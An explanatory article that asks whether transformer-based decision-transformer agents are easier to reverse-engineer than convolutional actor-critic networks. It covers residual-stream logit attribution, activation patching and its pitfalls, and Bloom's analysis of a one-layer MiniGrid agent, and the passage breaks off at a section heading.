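# Are transformer sequence-model agents easier to reverse-engineer than actor-critic networks?

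## What are the two kinds of agent, and what would make one easier to reverse-engineer?

Reverse-engineering a neural network means explaining its behaviour by what its internal parts represent and compute, and testing that explanation by intervening on those parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. Most recent research of this kind is on language models. A smaller body of work is on agents, which are networks that choose actions in a game, a simulated room or a robot's surroundings.

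Research on agents often uses two designs. An actor-critic network is usually convolutional or recurrent, learns by reinforcement learning, and has one output for choosing actions and another for predicting reward. A sequence-model agent is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, and picks each action by predicting how a record of observations, actions and rewards would continue. The comparison between them became explicit in early 2023, in the comments under Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), a post about a small transformer agent. A researcher working on a convolutional agent complained that it lacked the running sum found in standard transformers, to which every component adds its output and which an analyst can split up again. It is still unsettled how far interpretability tools depend on this sum. In their November 2026 survey,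 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues list transferability beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

### Reinforcement learning

An agent in reinforcement learning acts step by step. At each step it receives an observation, such as a screen image or a grid of symbols, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into probabilities over actions is the agent's policy. A trajectory is the record of a stretch of play, with its observations, actions and rewards in order, and the return is the total reward along it. Many algorithms discount later rewards. Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as

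g = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return.

Papers often write "state" when they mean "observation". Strictly, the state is a complete description of the environment, and an observation may cover only part of it, such as the few squares in front of the agent. An agent with partial observations needs some memory to act well.

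In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers experience while it learns, so each change in its policy also changes the data it learns from next. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of trajectories recorded from another policy. This matters for reverse-engineering because an odd habit in an offline agent may have come from the policy that produced its data.

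### Actor-critic networks

An actor-critic network first passes each observation through an encoder, which for images is normally a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations laid out like the image. The activations then pass through a non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Pooling layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Some agents then pass the result through a recurrent layer, which gives the agent a memory by carrying a vector from one time step to the next.

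The network ends in two heads. The policy head (the actor) gives each action a score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The value head (the critic) outputs a single number, the return the network predicts from the current situation.

The critic is used for training. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares the return the agent obtained with the return the critic predicted. If the return was higher than predicted, the algorithm makes the actions in that stretch more probable, and if it was lower, less probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm in work on reverse-engineering agents, keeps each update small. It computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and the training objective does not improve further when an update pushes that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. IMPALA is a system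 for large-scale training in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their trajectories to a central learner. The learner reweights the trajectories because the copies run slightly outdated policies. Researchers also use the name IMPALA for the convolutional network that came with the system, which they often train with PPO.

The critic's output doesn't affect the agent's actions during play. But the actor and critic usually share an encoder, so an analyst who finds a feature there still has to work out whether the actor, the critic or both use it.

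### Decision transformers

The best-known sequence-model agent is the decision transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced as a method for offline reinforcement learning. Their first step is to rewrite each recorded trajectory. In place of the reward at each step they put the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

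The trajectory becomes the sequence R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂ and so on, where R̂ is a return, s a state and a an action. Each item is one token, a position in the transformer's input represented by a vector. A learned linear layer turns each return, state or action into this vector, called an embedding. The three tokens of a time step also share a second learned vector that encodes the time. The transformer receives the last K time steps, or 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues used K = 30 for most of the Atari games they tried.

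The network learns by supervised prediction, without a critic. At each state token, it predicts the action that the recorded player took next. At test time, the user sets the first return-to-go to request a level of performance, such as 1 for success or 0 for failure. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, and the agent acts again.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with the search for a shortest path on a graph. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, and the training data consist only of random walks. The trained network can still produce shortest paths when the user asks for the highest possible return, even though it saw no expert demonstrations. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still describes a decision transformer as a causal transformer that predicts actions from past returns-to-go, states and actions,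 and then lists several variants. Other sequence-model agents differ more from the original decision transformer. The trajectory transformer, for example, predicts future states and rewards as well as actions, which allows it to plan.

The return-to-go also gives an analyst an input to vary that ordinary actor-critic networks lack. The analyst can hold the observation fixed, change the requested return, and look for the parts of the network whose activity changes along with the behaviour. Bloom thought this could be a potent way to find circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a particular computation. This advantage comes from the input, though, so a convolutional network given a requested return would have it too.

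### Attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. A standard layer contains two sorts of component.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the receiving token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. A final matrix converts this sum into the head's output. A decision transformer predicts the action from the state token, so the requested return can influence the action only if some head carries information from the return token to the state token.

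The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It has two linear layers with a non-linear function between them.

Both sorts of component add their output to the token's vector and leave the rest of it in place. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers interact only through it. After the last layer, the vector at the state token is

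final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs.

The action logits are a linear function of this vector, apart from a rescaling step (layer normalisation) in most models. An analyst can therefore write any logit as a sum with one term per component. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since even ResNets, the most similar widely used architecture, apply non-linear functions to their residual stream or whenever a layer reads from it.

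The residual stream is linear only in a narrow sense. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, accepts that the updates are additive but denies that the stream is linear in any respect that significantly helps an analyst. The objection is reasonable because each component's output is still a non-linear function of what earlier components have added. An analyst can use the sum to see how much a head contributed to a decision, but not why the head produced that output. Attention weights are a poor substitute for that explanation. Agarwal and colleagues cite findings from language processing that these weights do not reliably predict a component's importance. Some transformer agents also do not use a simple sum. For example, the gated transformer-XL, a variant that stabilises reinforcement learning, replaces the addition with learned gates.

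### The exchange of 2023

Bloom's post described a decision transformer for a small grid world. Alex Turner replied that a team Turner was supervising in MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, was already doing similar work on Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games. The team had reproduced agents that look for cheese in a maze. Bloom then asked, "What are the pros/cons of doing DT vs actor-critic MI?" (DT is the decision transformer, and MI is mechanistic interpretability, the usual name for this kind of reverse-engineering.) Bloom added that one might compare analogous circuits in the two, and said they had no experience with convolutional networks.

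Turner told Bloom that the team's network was trained with PPO, but gave no list of pros and cons. He offered to discuss the rest in person, since the team was publishing little until other people had registered their predictions. Turner came closest to answering elsewhere in the thread, where an anonymous reader had asked what sort of agent the team was using. There he called the network "mech-int-ungodly", sketched its layers, and named one challenge: "no linearity from decomposing an ongoing residual stream into head-contributions".

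In the sketch, the maze network has six residual additions but no sum that runs unbroken from the input to the logits. The network has three blocks. Each starts with a convolution and a pooling step, followed by two smaller units that each apply two convolutions and add the result to their own input. That makes fifteen convolutional layers (Turner's comment gives sixteen). After the blocks come a ReLU, a fully connected layer, another ReLU, and then the policy and value heads. The convolution and pooling step interrupt the sum at the start of each block, and the fully connected layer ends it before the heads.

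Turner was reporting an early impression, a few weeks into the project, and said in the same thread that the work was going "quite well". The missing sum ruled out one convenient method, but the team was evidently making progress with others.

### Four meanings of "easier"

Bloom's question has no single answer until "easier" is defined. The word could mean at least four things here, and an agent can be easy to reverse-engineer in one sense and hard in another.

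Effort is the work an analyst must do before the first causal finding. A causal finding means that changing an internal part of the network changes its behaviour in an informative way. Bloom's study began as the final project of a training course, and Bloom located several behaviours just by switching off single components. The effort was low partly because Bloom could build on TransformerLens, an existing library for looking inside transformers, so comparing effort between the two kinds of agent also partly measures differences in the available tools.

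Coverage is the share of the agent's behaviour that the explanation accounts for. Bloom could attribute the agent's obstacle avoidance mainly to one attention head but could not fully explain why the agent tends to travel clockwise around the grid.

Depth is the level at which an explanation stops. A shallow explanation describes only activations, for example that a channel is active when the goal is near and that overwriting it changes the agent's route. A deeper one uses the weights to explain how the network computes those activations.

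Robustness is how well the account holds up under intervention, including inputs and edits the analyst did not have in mind when forming it. Bloom claimed little on this point, calling the analysis a proof of concept and warning that relying on linear attribution might have hidden counter-examples.

### What changes along with the architecture

The two agents in the 2023 exchange differed in much more than their architecture.

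| | Bloom's decision transformer | The maze network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer with a residual stream | Convolutional blocks with policy and value heads |
| Input | Numerical codes for the objects, colours and states in a 7-by-7 grid, plus a return-to-go | Pixels |
| Training | Predicting actions in recorded play | PPO on the agent's own play |
| Size | One layer, two attention heads, vectors of 128 numbers | Fifteen convolutional layers |
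| Task | Reach a fixed goal square among moving obstacles | Find cheese in a maze |

Any of the differences in the table could make one agent easier to explain than the other. A one-layer network has fewer places to search, whatever its type. If the input is symbolic, the analyst doesn't have to work out how the network recognises a wall, which may be a large part of the analysis for an agent that works from pixels. The numbers assigned to the symbols also matter. Bloom's first encoding used 6 for obstacles and 8 for the goal, and early versions of the agent avoided both.

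These factors often occur together in published studies, but they don't have to. Chen and colleagues put a convolutional encoder before their decision transformer when the observations are images, so that agent includes the type of component that Turner found awkward. Transformers can also learn online. Agarwal and colleagues describe several that do, including an actor-critic system that uses a transformer to control voltage in power networks. Bloom's software, which has the same title as the post, *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, is meant for transformer agents of either sort and includes scripts for training agents online with PPO.

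The analyst's own choices can also confound the comparison. Bloom removed layer normalisation and some non-linear functions from the original design to make the model more linear, then tuned the training to make the network as interpretable as possible. That included continuing long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully. Bloom also found some evidence that the model performed well long before it became interpretable. If so, two networks with the same architecture, task and score can differ a good deal in how easy they are to reverse-engineer, and comparing a network tuned for analysis with one that wasn't would favour the first, whatever their architectures.

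Bloom's decision transformer learned to imitate recorded play from a PPO agent, so the two training methods were not independent. The follow-up post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023), uses the same arrangement with a larger transformer and a teacher that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. Bloom proposes comparing the action preferences of the teacher and the transformer directly, to see whether the differences reflect built-in tendencies of transformers. This comparison would hold the task fixed, but the architecture and the training method would still change together.

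## What does a residual stream let an analyst do that other networks do not?

Turner's complaint about the maze network concerned one feature of transformers, the running sum, which lets an analyst calculate how much each component pushed the agent towards one action rather than another. Analysts need other tools to find out how a component computed its contribution, and several of these tools also work on convolutional and recurrent networks.

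### Splitting an action's logit

In symbols, the final vector at a decision transformer's state token is

x = e + h₁ + … + hₙ + m₁ + … + m_L,

where e is the embedding, each h is the output of an attention head and each m is the output of an MLP. The network's last matrix, the unembedding, contains one vector uₐ for each action a. If the network has no layer normalisation, the action's logit is the dot product of uₐ and x (plus a constant in some models), which an analyst can expand term by term:

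logit(a) = uₐ·x = uₐ·e + uₐ·h₁ + … + uₐ·hₙ + uₐ·m₁ + … + uₐ·m_L.

Direct logit attribution splits an action's logit into the amounts that each component adds. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a paper on how language models recall facts, extends this split to single MLP neurons, whose outputs also add up.

The logit of a single action is not very informative on its own. The softmax function computes the probability of action a as exp(logit(a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions, so adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. A component that did this would look important in the split but have no influence on what the agent does. The difference between two logits avoids the problem, because shared additions cancel. It also has a plain meaning, as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

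logit(a) − logit(b) = log(p(a) / p(b)).

Analysts usually take the dot product of each component's output with uₐ − u_b, the preference direction for action a over action b. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) derives the same quantity for pairs of words in a language model. When an agent has more than two actions, comparing only two of them leaves out part of the choice. Bloom's agent could move forward, turn left or turn right, but Bloom still found it useful to compare forward with right because the logits for the two turns were highly correlated.

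In an invented example, a one-layer agent with two heads has an obstacle in front of it. The contributions to "forward minus right" are +2.0 from the state embedding, −0.3 from head 0, −1.9 from head 1 and −0.6 from the MLP. They sum to −0.8, so the agent turns right. Going forward is exp(−0.8), or about 0.45, times as probable as turning right. The split shows that the embedding alone would favour going forward, and that head 1 does the most to prevent it.

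### Where a head looks and what it writes

An analyst can take head 1's score of −1.9 apart further by using the head's weights. At the state token, the head's output is

h = Σⱼ Aⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the vector at token j and Aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to that token. The matrix W_V turns the vector into a value, and W_O writes the value back into the residual stream. The attention shares come from a softmax over the scores xₛᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, where xₛ is the vector at the state token.

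Elhage and colleagues call the product W_Qᵀ W_K the QK (query-key) circuit and the product W_O W_V the OV (output-value) circuit. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes when it attends to them. An analyst can study the two separately, because a token that receives a given amount of attention has the same effect on the output wherever that attention comes from.

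Each head's contribution therefore splits again by source token, with one term Aⱼ (uₐ − u_b)·W_O W_V xⱼ for each token j. In the invented example, suppose head 1 gives 0.9 of its attention to the state token and 0.1 to the return token, and that with full attention the state token would contribute −2.2 and the return token +0.8. The head's contribution is then 0.9 × (−2.2) + 0.1 × 0.8 = −1.9. Requesting a different return could change this number by shifting the attention or by changing what the head writes from the return token.

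Elhage and colleagues extend this idea by "freezing" attention patterns. They run the network once to record all the attention shares, then run it again with those shares held fixed. In a transformer that has only attention layers and no normalisation, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, so the analyst can multiply the matrices together to find the effect of every path from an input to a logit.

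This result is strong, but it applies to a simplified network. MLPs make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues describe their limited understanding of MLPs as a major weakness. Direct logit attribution measures how much an MLP adds to a preference, but MLPs have no counterpart to the QK and OV circuits that would explain why it adds that amount.

### Patching one token at a time

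Attribution is arithmetic on a single run of the network. To test whether a component causes a behaviour, an analyst has to intervene, most commonly by activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises choosing two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the same grid with and without an obstacle ahead. The analyst runs the network on one input (the clean one) and saves its activations, then runs it on the other (the corrupted one) with one activation replaced by its saved value, and records the change in output.

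If D is the logit difference between two actions, the usual measure of success is

restored share = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. In the invented example, suppose D is −0.8 with the obstacle and +1.6 without it. If copying head 1's output from the run with the obstacle into the run without it gives −0.2, the restored share is (−0.2 − 1.6) / (−0.8 − 1.6) = 0.75.

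In a transformer, the analyst can patch a single token to trace how information moves between tokens. For example, two runs of a multi-layer decision transformer might have the same observation but different requested returns. At first the runs differ only at the return token, so a patch there has the full effect. Once an attention head has copied the requested return to the state token, a patch at the return token has little effect and a patch at the state token has a large one. Repeating the test at each layer shows where the transfer happens.

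The direction of the patch matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small logic circuits to show that these tests can give different answers. If an agent stops only when two heads both detect an obstacle, restoring one head does not bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one changes nothing.

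Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures. Probabilities exaggerate some effects and hide others, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. The logit difference can mislead too, because a patch that simply damages the network pushes all actions towards equal probability. This shrinks the wrong action's lead and looks like partial recovery. Checking the individual logits helps to catch the error.

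### What LayerNorm and ReLU do to the sum

Most transformers apply layer normalisation (LayerNorm) just before the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. A common variant, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction. Subtracting the average and multiplying by learned numbers are linear operations, so an analyst can fold them into the preference direction. Only the division remains, and it divides every component by the same number.

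Gao and Gao (2026) write out this version of the sum for language models of three to four billion parameters in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They compared the sum with the model's own output in two of these models, and the average error was below 0.05 nats (the natural unit for logit differences). In an example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the components add up to 0.04 more than the exact difference of 4.31. The sum is therefore reliable if the scale stays fixed at its value from the run, an assumption that *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) states.

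The scale changes when the analyst removes a component. The table below continues the invented example with a scale of 2. Without head 1, the other three components add up to +1.1, or 0.55 after dividing by 2. But if removing head 1 also shrinks the vector so that the scale drops to 1.6, the true result is 0.69.

| Component | Contribution to "forward minus right" | After division by a scale of 2 | Output of a ReLU on the sum without this component |
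|---|---|---|---|
| State embedding | +2.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Head 0 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Head 1 | −1.9 | −0.95 | 1.1 |
| MLP | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| All four together | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 (nothing removed) |

This error affects the sizes of the attributed effects more than their rankings. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares simple attribution with patching only the direct path from a component to the logits, which accounts for the normalisation, and the results differ mainly in magnitude. But the magnitudes can matter. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that when an analyst removes a head, the change of scale offsets around 30% of the head's direct effect on average. Bloom's agent avoids the issue because it has no LayerNorm.

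Applying a ReLU to the same sum would make the contributions even harder to separate, as the last column shows. The total is −0.8, so the output is zero despite four sizeable contributions. Removing either head 0 or the MLP alone leaves the output at zero, but removing both raises the sum, and so the output, to +0.1. No fixed set of shares can describe this, because each component's effect depends on which others are present.

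### Where the sum ends in actor-critic networks

The maze network is an IMPALA network, and the sum within each of its blocks works much as it does in a transformer, because the output equals the pooled input plus the outputs of two small convolutional units. The next block begins with a convolution, which is linear and so acts on each of these three terms separately. The pooling step that follows keeps only the largest value in each patch. Which value is largest depends on all three terms together, so an analyst can't divide the result among them.

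After the last block, the sum passes through two ReLUs and a fully connected layer before it reaches the policy and value heads. An analyst can therefore still attribute each logit exactly, but only to the units of the last hidden layer. Each of these units can depend on the entire image, so an analyst who finds that one raises the "left" logit still knows little about which earlier computation was responsible. In a transformer, the terms of the sum come from components in every layer.

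Gated recurrent networks are a less clear-cut case. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of a residual stream back partly to the LSTM, a recurrent layer that keeps a memory vector c and updates it at each step t:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ jₜ.

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, j is the new content, and the gates i and f control how much new content enters and how much old memory remains. The memory is a sum over time, in which the content from step t is multiplied by its input gate and every later forget gate. However, the gates depend on the observations and on earlier activations, and the layer applies a non-linear function and an output gate before passing the memory on. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) studies an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that has three convolutional layers of this kind and runs them three times per move.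 Its memory therefore goes through nine gated updates in sequence before each action.

An analyst can recover an exact sum for any one observation by freezing the ReLU and pooling steps, much as Elhage and colleagues freeze attention. At a given input, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and each pooling step selects one value. With those choices fixed, the rest of a convolutional network is linear apart from constant terms. But the sum then leaves out each component's effect on whether a unit is on or off. In the table's example, all four components would receive zero because the unit is off, even though head 1 is the reason it is off.

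The transformer's advantage is that its residual stream is a sum of many terms, and the analyst knows which component produced each one. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on all the others. This is formally correct, but a sum with only one nonzero term can't show an analyst which earlier layer mattered.

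When the sum is missing, integrated gradients can supply approximate shares. The method moves the activations gradually from a baseline to their actual values and averages the gradient of the output along the way. The share of activation i is

(actual valueᵢ − baseline valueᵢ) × average gradient with respect to i.

The shares add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. For a linear sum, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step is enough to compute them. Bloom therefore describes logit attribution as a single-step version of integrated gradients, which other researchers had used on an agent with a large convolutional component. For a ReLU, the shares depend on the baseline. If all four inputs in the table start at zero, the unit never switches on and every share is zero. If only head 1 starts at zero and the other three stay at their actual values, head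 1's share is −1.1.

Activation patching needs no such substitute, since it only requires overwriting an activation. In a convolutional network, the natural thing to patch is a channel, or one location within a channel, instead of a head or a token. Analysts can therefore use the causal part of the toolkit on both kinds of agent and calculate the restored share with the same formula.

### Directions that need a search and channels that don't

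Convolutional networks also have an advantage over the residual stream. The stream has no privileged basis, so an analyst has no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match and get a network that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates.

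*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that randomly rotating the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter language model changed the loss by less than retraining from a different random start would. The model used a form of normalisation that treats all directions alike. However, in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. The paper rules out LayerNorm as the cause, presents strong evidence against rounding errors, and provisionally attributes the extreme values to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update for each weight separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this, reporting that the effect disappears in models trained with plain gradient descent. The extreme values don't help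 an analyst much, because transformers trained with a rotated stream did not have them there and performed just as well.

Channels are different because the ReLU acts on each one separately. Rotating a set of channels before a ReLU gives a different result from rotating them afterwards, so the network's behaviour depends on these particular coordinates, and training can favour features that line up with them. A channel also keeps the layout of the image, so an analyst can display it next to the observation and see where it is active. Taufeeque and colleagues read an agent's planned moves directly from single channels in this way.

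In a residual stream, the analyst must search for meaningful directions. A linear probe looks for a direction that predicts a known fact, such as the position of the goal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Distributed alignment search learns a transformation of the activations such that swapping part of the result between inputs changes the network's behaviour as a hypothesis predicts. Any of these searches can also find directions that the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier demonstration of this for distributed alignment search.

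The search is likely to get harder with depth. Elhage and colleagues note that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and about as many neurons have yet to read from it. They expect such crowded activations to be unusually difficult to interpret. A small agent is easier to search because the input embeddings and the unembedding already give the analyst some directions. A one-layer network has little between them left to search.

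A privileged basis makes readable units likely but doesn't guarantee them. The neurons in a transformer's MLPs have a privileged basis for the same reason channels do, yet Elhage and colleagues had limited success in finding neurons with a single clear meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the usual explanation, that when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

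When two layers have no non-linear function between them, an analyst can multiply their weights together, but the coordinates between them are arbitrary. The Sokoban network's encoder consists of two convolutional layers connected this way, so its own channels have no privileged basis. Taufeeque and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the encoder's weights with those of the next layer, which gave them filters that map pixels directly to the recurrent layer's gates. Transformers have this linear structure along the whole residual stream, whereas most convolutional agents have it only in places.

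### When the tools mislead

Direct logit attribution credits the last component to write a piece of information to the residual stream, which may not be the component that computed it. For example, Gao and Gao gave a language model a list of example sentences with arbitrary labels, followed by a new sentence to label. According to direct attribution, attention heads in the last six layers supplied +0.66 of an average preference of +0.68 for the right label. Heads in the nine layers before them supplied only +0.14, and late MLPs subtracted a little. Gao and Gao then patched twenty of the earlier heads with activations from a prompt in which one example sentence belonged to the other class. This patch produced about 60% of the full difference between the two prompts. The earlier heads were retrieving the label, and later components passed much of that information on to the logits.

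The direct score can even have the wrong sign. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that a later head may cancel what an earlier one wrote, and that some information affects the answer only after an MLP has transformed it. In the invented example, the MLP reads what head 1 writes, so head 1 may be responsible for part of the MLP's −0.6. Removing the head would then change the preference by more than 1.9. Such gaps between the direct score and the effect of removal should grow with depth. Measurements in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) show that removing an early layer of a language model can have a large total effect even when the layer has almost no direct effect on the output.

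Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is, because later components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% for this self-repair, which would leave only 30% of the component's effect visible. *The Hydra Effect* attributes most of the response in later layers to such compensation, with the strongest case at layer 23 of 32. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that most earlier work identified the compensating components only after deleting something. It instead measures how the effect of a direction changes as the strength of a particular group of components varies. All these measurements come from language models. A one-layer agent has less room for self-repair, since only an MLP and perhaps a normalisation step follow its heads.

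Attention weights are an unreliable guide to a component's importance, and they can also mislead an analyst about how a head works. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. An induction head can find its target only because a head in an earlier layer has marked each word with the one before it. An analyst who looks only at the induction head's attention pattern, which seems self-explanatory, would miss this.

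High attention can also occur when a head has no useful target. The attention weights always add up to one, so the weight must still go somewhere. In Gao and Gao's models, it goes to the first word of the prompt. If a decision transformer's input holds only a return and a state, each head can attend only to those two, so strong attention to the return may serve only to keep weight off the state.

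Patching has a more general problem, which affects both architectures. Overwriting an activation may put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Grant and colleagues show this with a tiny ReLU network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. When they added the average difference between the two classes' activations to the activations for class B inputs, the network classified them as A. But in one of their two test cases, the entire score for A came from a unit that stays off for every natural input of either class. An analyst who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the patch had reproduced the network's normal route to A.

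Even swapping values between real activations can have this effect. Grant and colleagues give the example of activations that always lie within a circle of radius r. Taking one coordinate from (r, 0) and the other from (0, r) can produce (r, r), which lies outside the circle. Patching a single channel from another maze carries the same risk, since it combines that channel's value with values in other channels that may never occur with it in normal play.

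The choice of replacement values can decide the outcome of a test. Where the model gives its answer, Gao and Gao kept only the heads in their proposed explanation active and replaced the output of all other heads with averages from ordinary text. On one set of prompts, this test could not distinguish a good explanation from a bad one, because the preference for the right label fell from +1.13 to −0.79 with the proposed heads and to almost the same value, −0.83, with a random set. When they used averages from closely matched prompts instead, a slightly larger version of the proposed set preserved about 60% of the preference and clearly outperformed random heads. For an agent, the equivalent would be to take replacement values from similar positions in the same game.

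## How much of a sequence-model agent has been explained so far?

The most detailed explanation of a sequence-model agent is still the one Bloom gave for a one-layer decision transformer in early 2023. Researchers have since studied agents with more layers and a longer memory, but they have learned more about what these agents represent than about how they compute it.

### What each part of a one-layer agent does

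Bloom's agent plays Dynamic Obstacles, a task from MiniGrid, a suite of small grid worlds. It must reach a green square in the corner of a room while obstacles move about at random. Reaching the square gives a reward of up to 1, and walking into a wall or an obstacle gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode. Bloom trained decision transformers with zero, one or two layers and with contexts of one, three or nine time steps. The one-layer agent with a context of one time step was the most reliable. It chooses each action from just two tokens, the requested return and the current observation.

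Bloom first checked whether the agent's behaviour matches the return it is asked for. It does at three values. The agent usually fails when the requested return is −1, survives without reaching the goal at 0, and reaches the goal at about 0.9. A return of exactly 1 is impossible because the reward shrinks with time. Between these values the match is poor, partly because the training data contained no returns between −1 and 0 and few low positive ones.

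To act this way, the agent has to turn some behaviors on and off depending on the request. Bloom located these behaviors by ablation, replacing one component's output at a time with its average, and by direct logit attribution, comparing contributions to the "forward" and "right" logits.

| Behaviour | Return −1 | Return 0 | Return 0.9 | Component mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observation embedding |
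| Avoids obstacles | No | Yes | Yes | Head 1 |
| Avoids the goal | Yes | Yes | No | Head 0 when coming from above, the MLP when coming from the left |

With a request of −1, the agent normally stays off the goal. Removing head 0 makes it step onto the goal from above but not from the left, while removing the MLP makes it enter from the left. With a request of 0.9, removing head 1 makes the agent walk into obstacles. Both head ablations also weakened the MLP's push against moving forward, so the heads act partly through the MLP. Setting outputs to zero instead of their average gave similar results. Neither Bloom nor a commenter on the post had expected the behaviours to separate so cleanly, and Bloom saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models.

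The avoidance of walls comes down to simple arithmetic. The observation enters through a linear layer and the network has no LayerNorm, so each number in the observation adds a fixed multiple of itself to the preference for "forward" over "right". For the square directly ahead, Bloom found

contribution = 0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code.

A wall has object code 2 and colour code 5, which gives −3.17. The goal gives +1.42, an empty square +0.27 and an obstacle +0.14. The embedding alone therefore steers the agent away from walls and towards the goal, but not away from obstacles. These numbers depend on an awkward choice of codes, although Bloom later got mostly similar results with a cleaner encoding.

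This calculation covers only one of the 49 squares in view, and other squares also affect the preference. Walls are always next to other walls, and the goal is always the same colour and in the same corner, so the network could recognise each from several cues. Bloom could not fully work out which ones it uses.

### The obstacle-avoidance circuit

Since the embedding does not steer the agent away from obstacles, head 1 has to. Bloom's explanation of how it does so at positive returns has four steps:

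1. The return token's embedding is the requested return multiplied by a learned vector. This vector points towards "forward", with a dot product of about 1.13 with the forward-minus-right direction.
2. When the square ahead is not empty, head 1's QK circuit shifts attention from the return token to the observation.
3. Through head 1's OV circuit, a high object code in that square lowers the "forward" logit.
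4. The MLP amplifies the head's output, which helps it to outweigh the forward push that usually comes from the embedding.

When an obstacle is ahead, head 1 thus picks up less of the forward push from the return token and adds a push against going forward. It also adds this opposing push in front of the goal, which has an even higher object code than an obstacle. The agent still enters the goal when the requested return is high, presumably because the embedding favours the goal about ten times as strongly as it favours an obstacle.

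This account goes deeper than most explanations of agents because it uses the weights to explain why the head responds as it does, but it has gaps. The figure of 1.13 describes the return token's vector, which head 1 multiplies by its value and output matrices before adding the result to the observation token. Those matrices could change the size or sign of the result, so the figure is only indirect support for the first effect. The circuit also doesn't explain why the agent stops avoiding obstacles when the request is −1. Bloom found that head 1 does not encourage the agent to hit them in that case. Ablating the whole head showed that it matters but did not test the separate steps, and Bloom left activation patching for later work.

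Bloom called the result "only weak evidence" that the same methods would work on more complicated decision transformers. This agent was easier to analyze because it was small, had settings tuned for interpretability, and used no history. With a longer context, the analyst would also have to work out which past moments a head uses and how heads in successive layers work together.

### Following an instruction through MemoryDT

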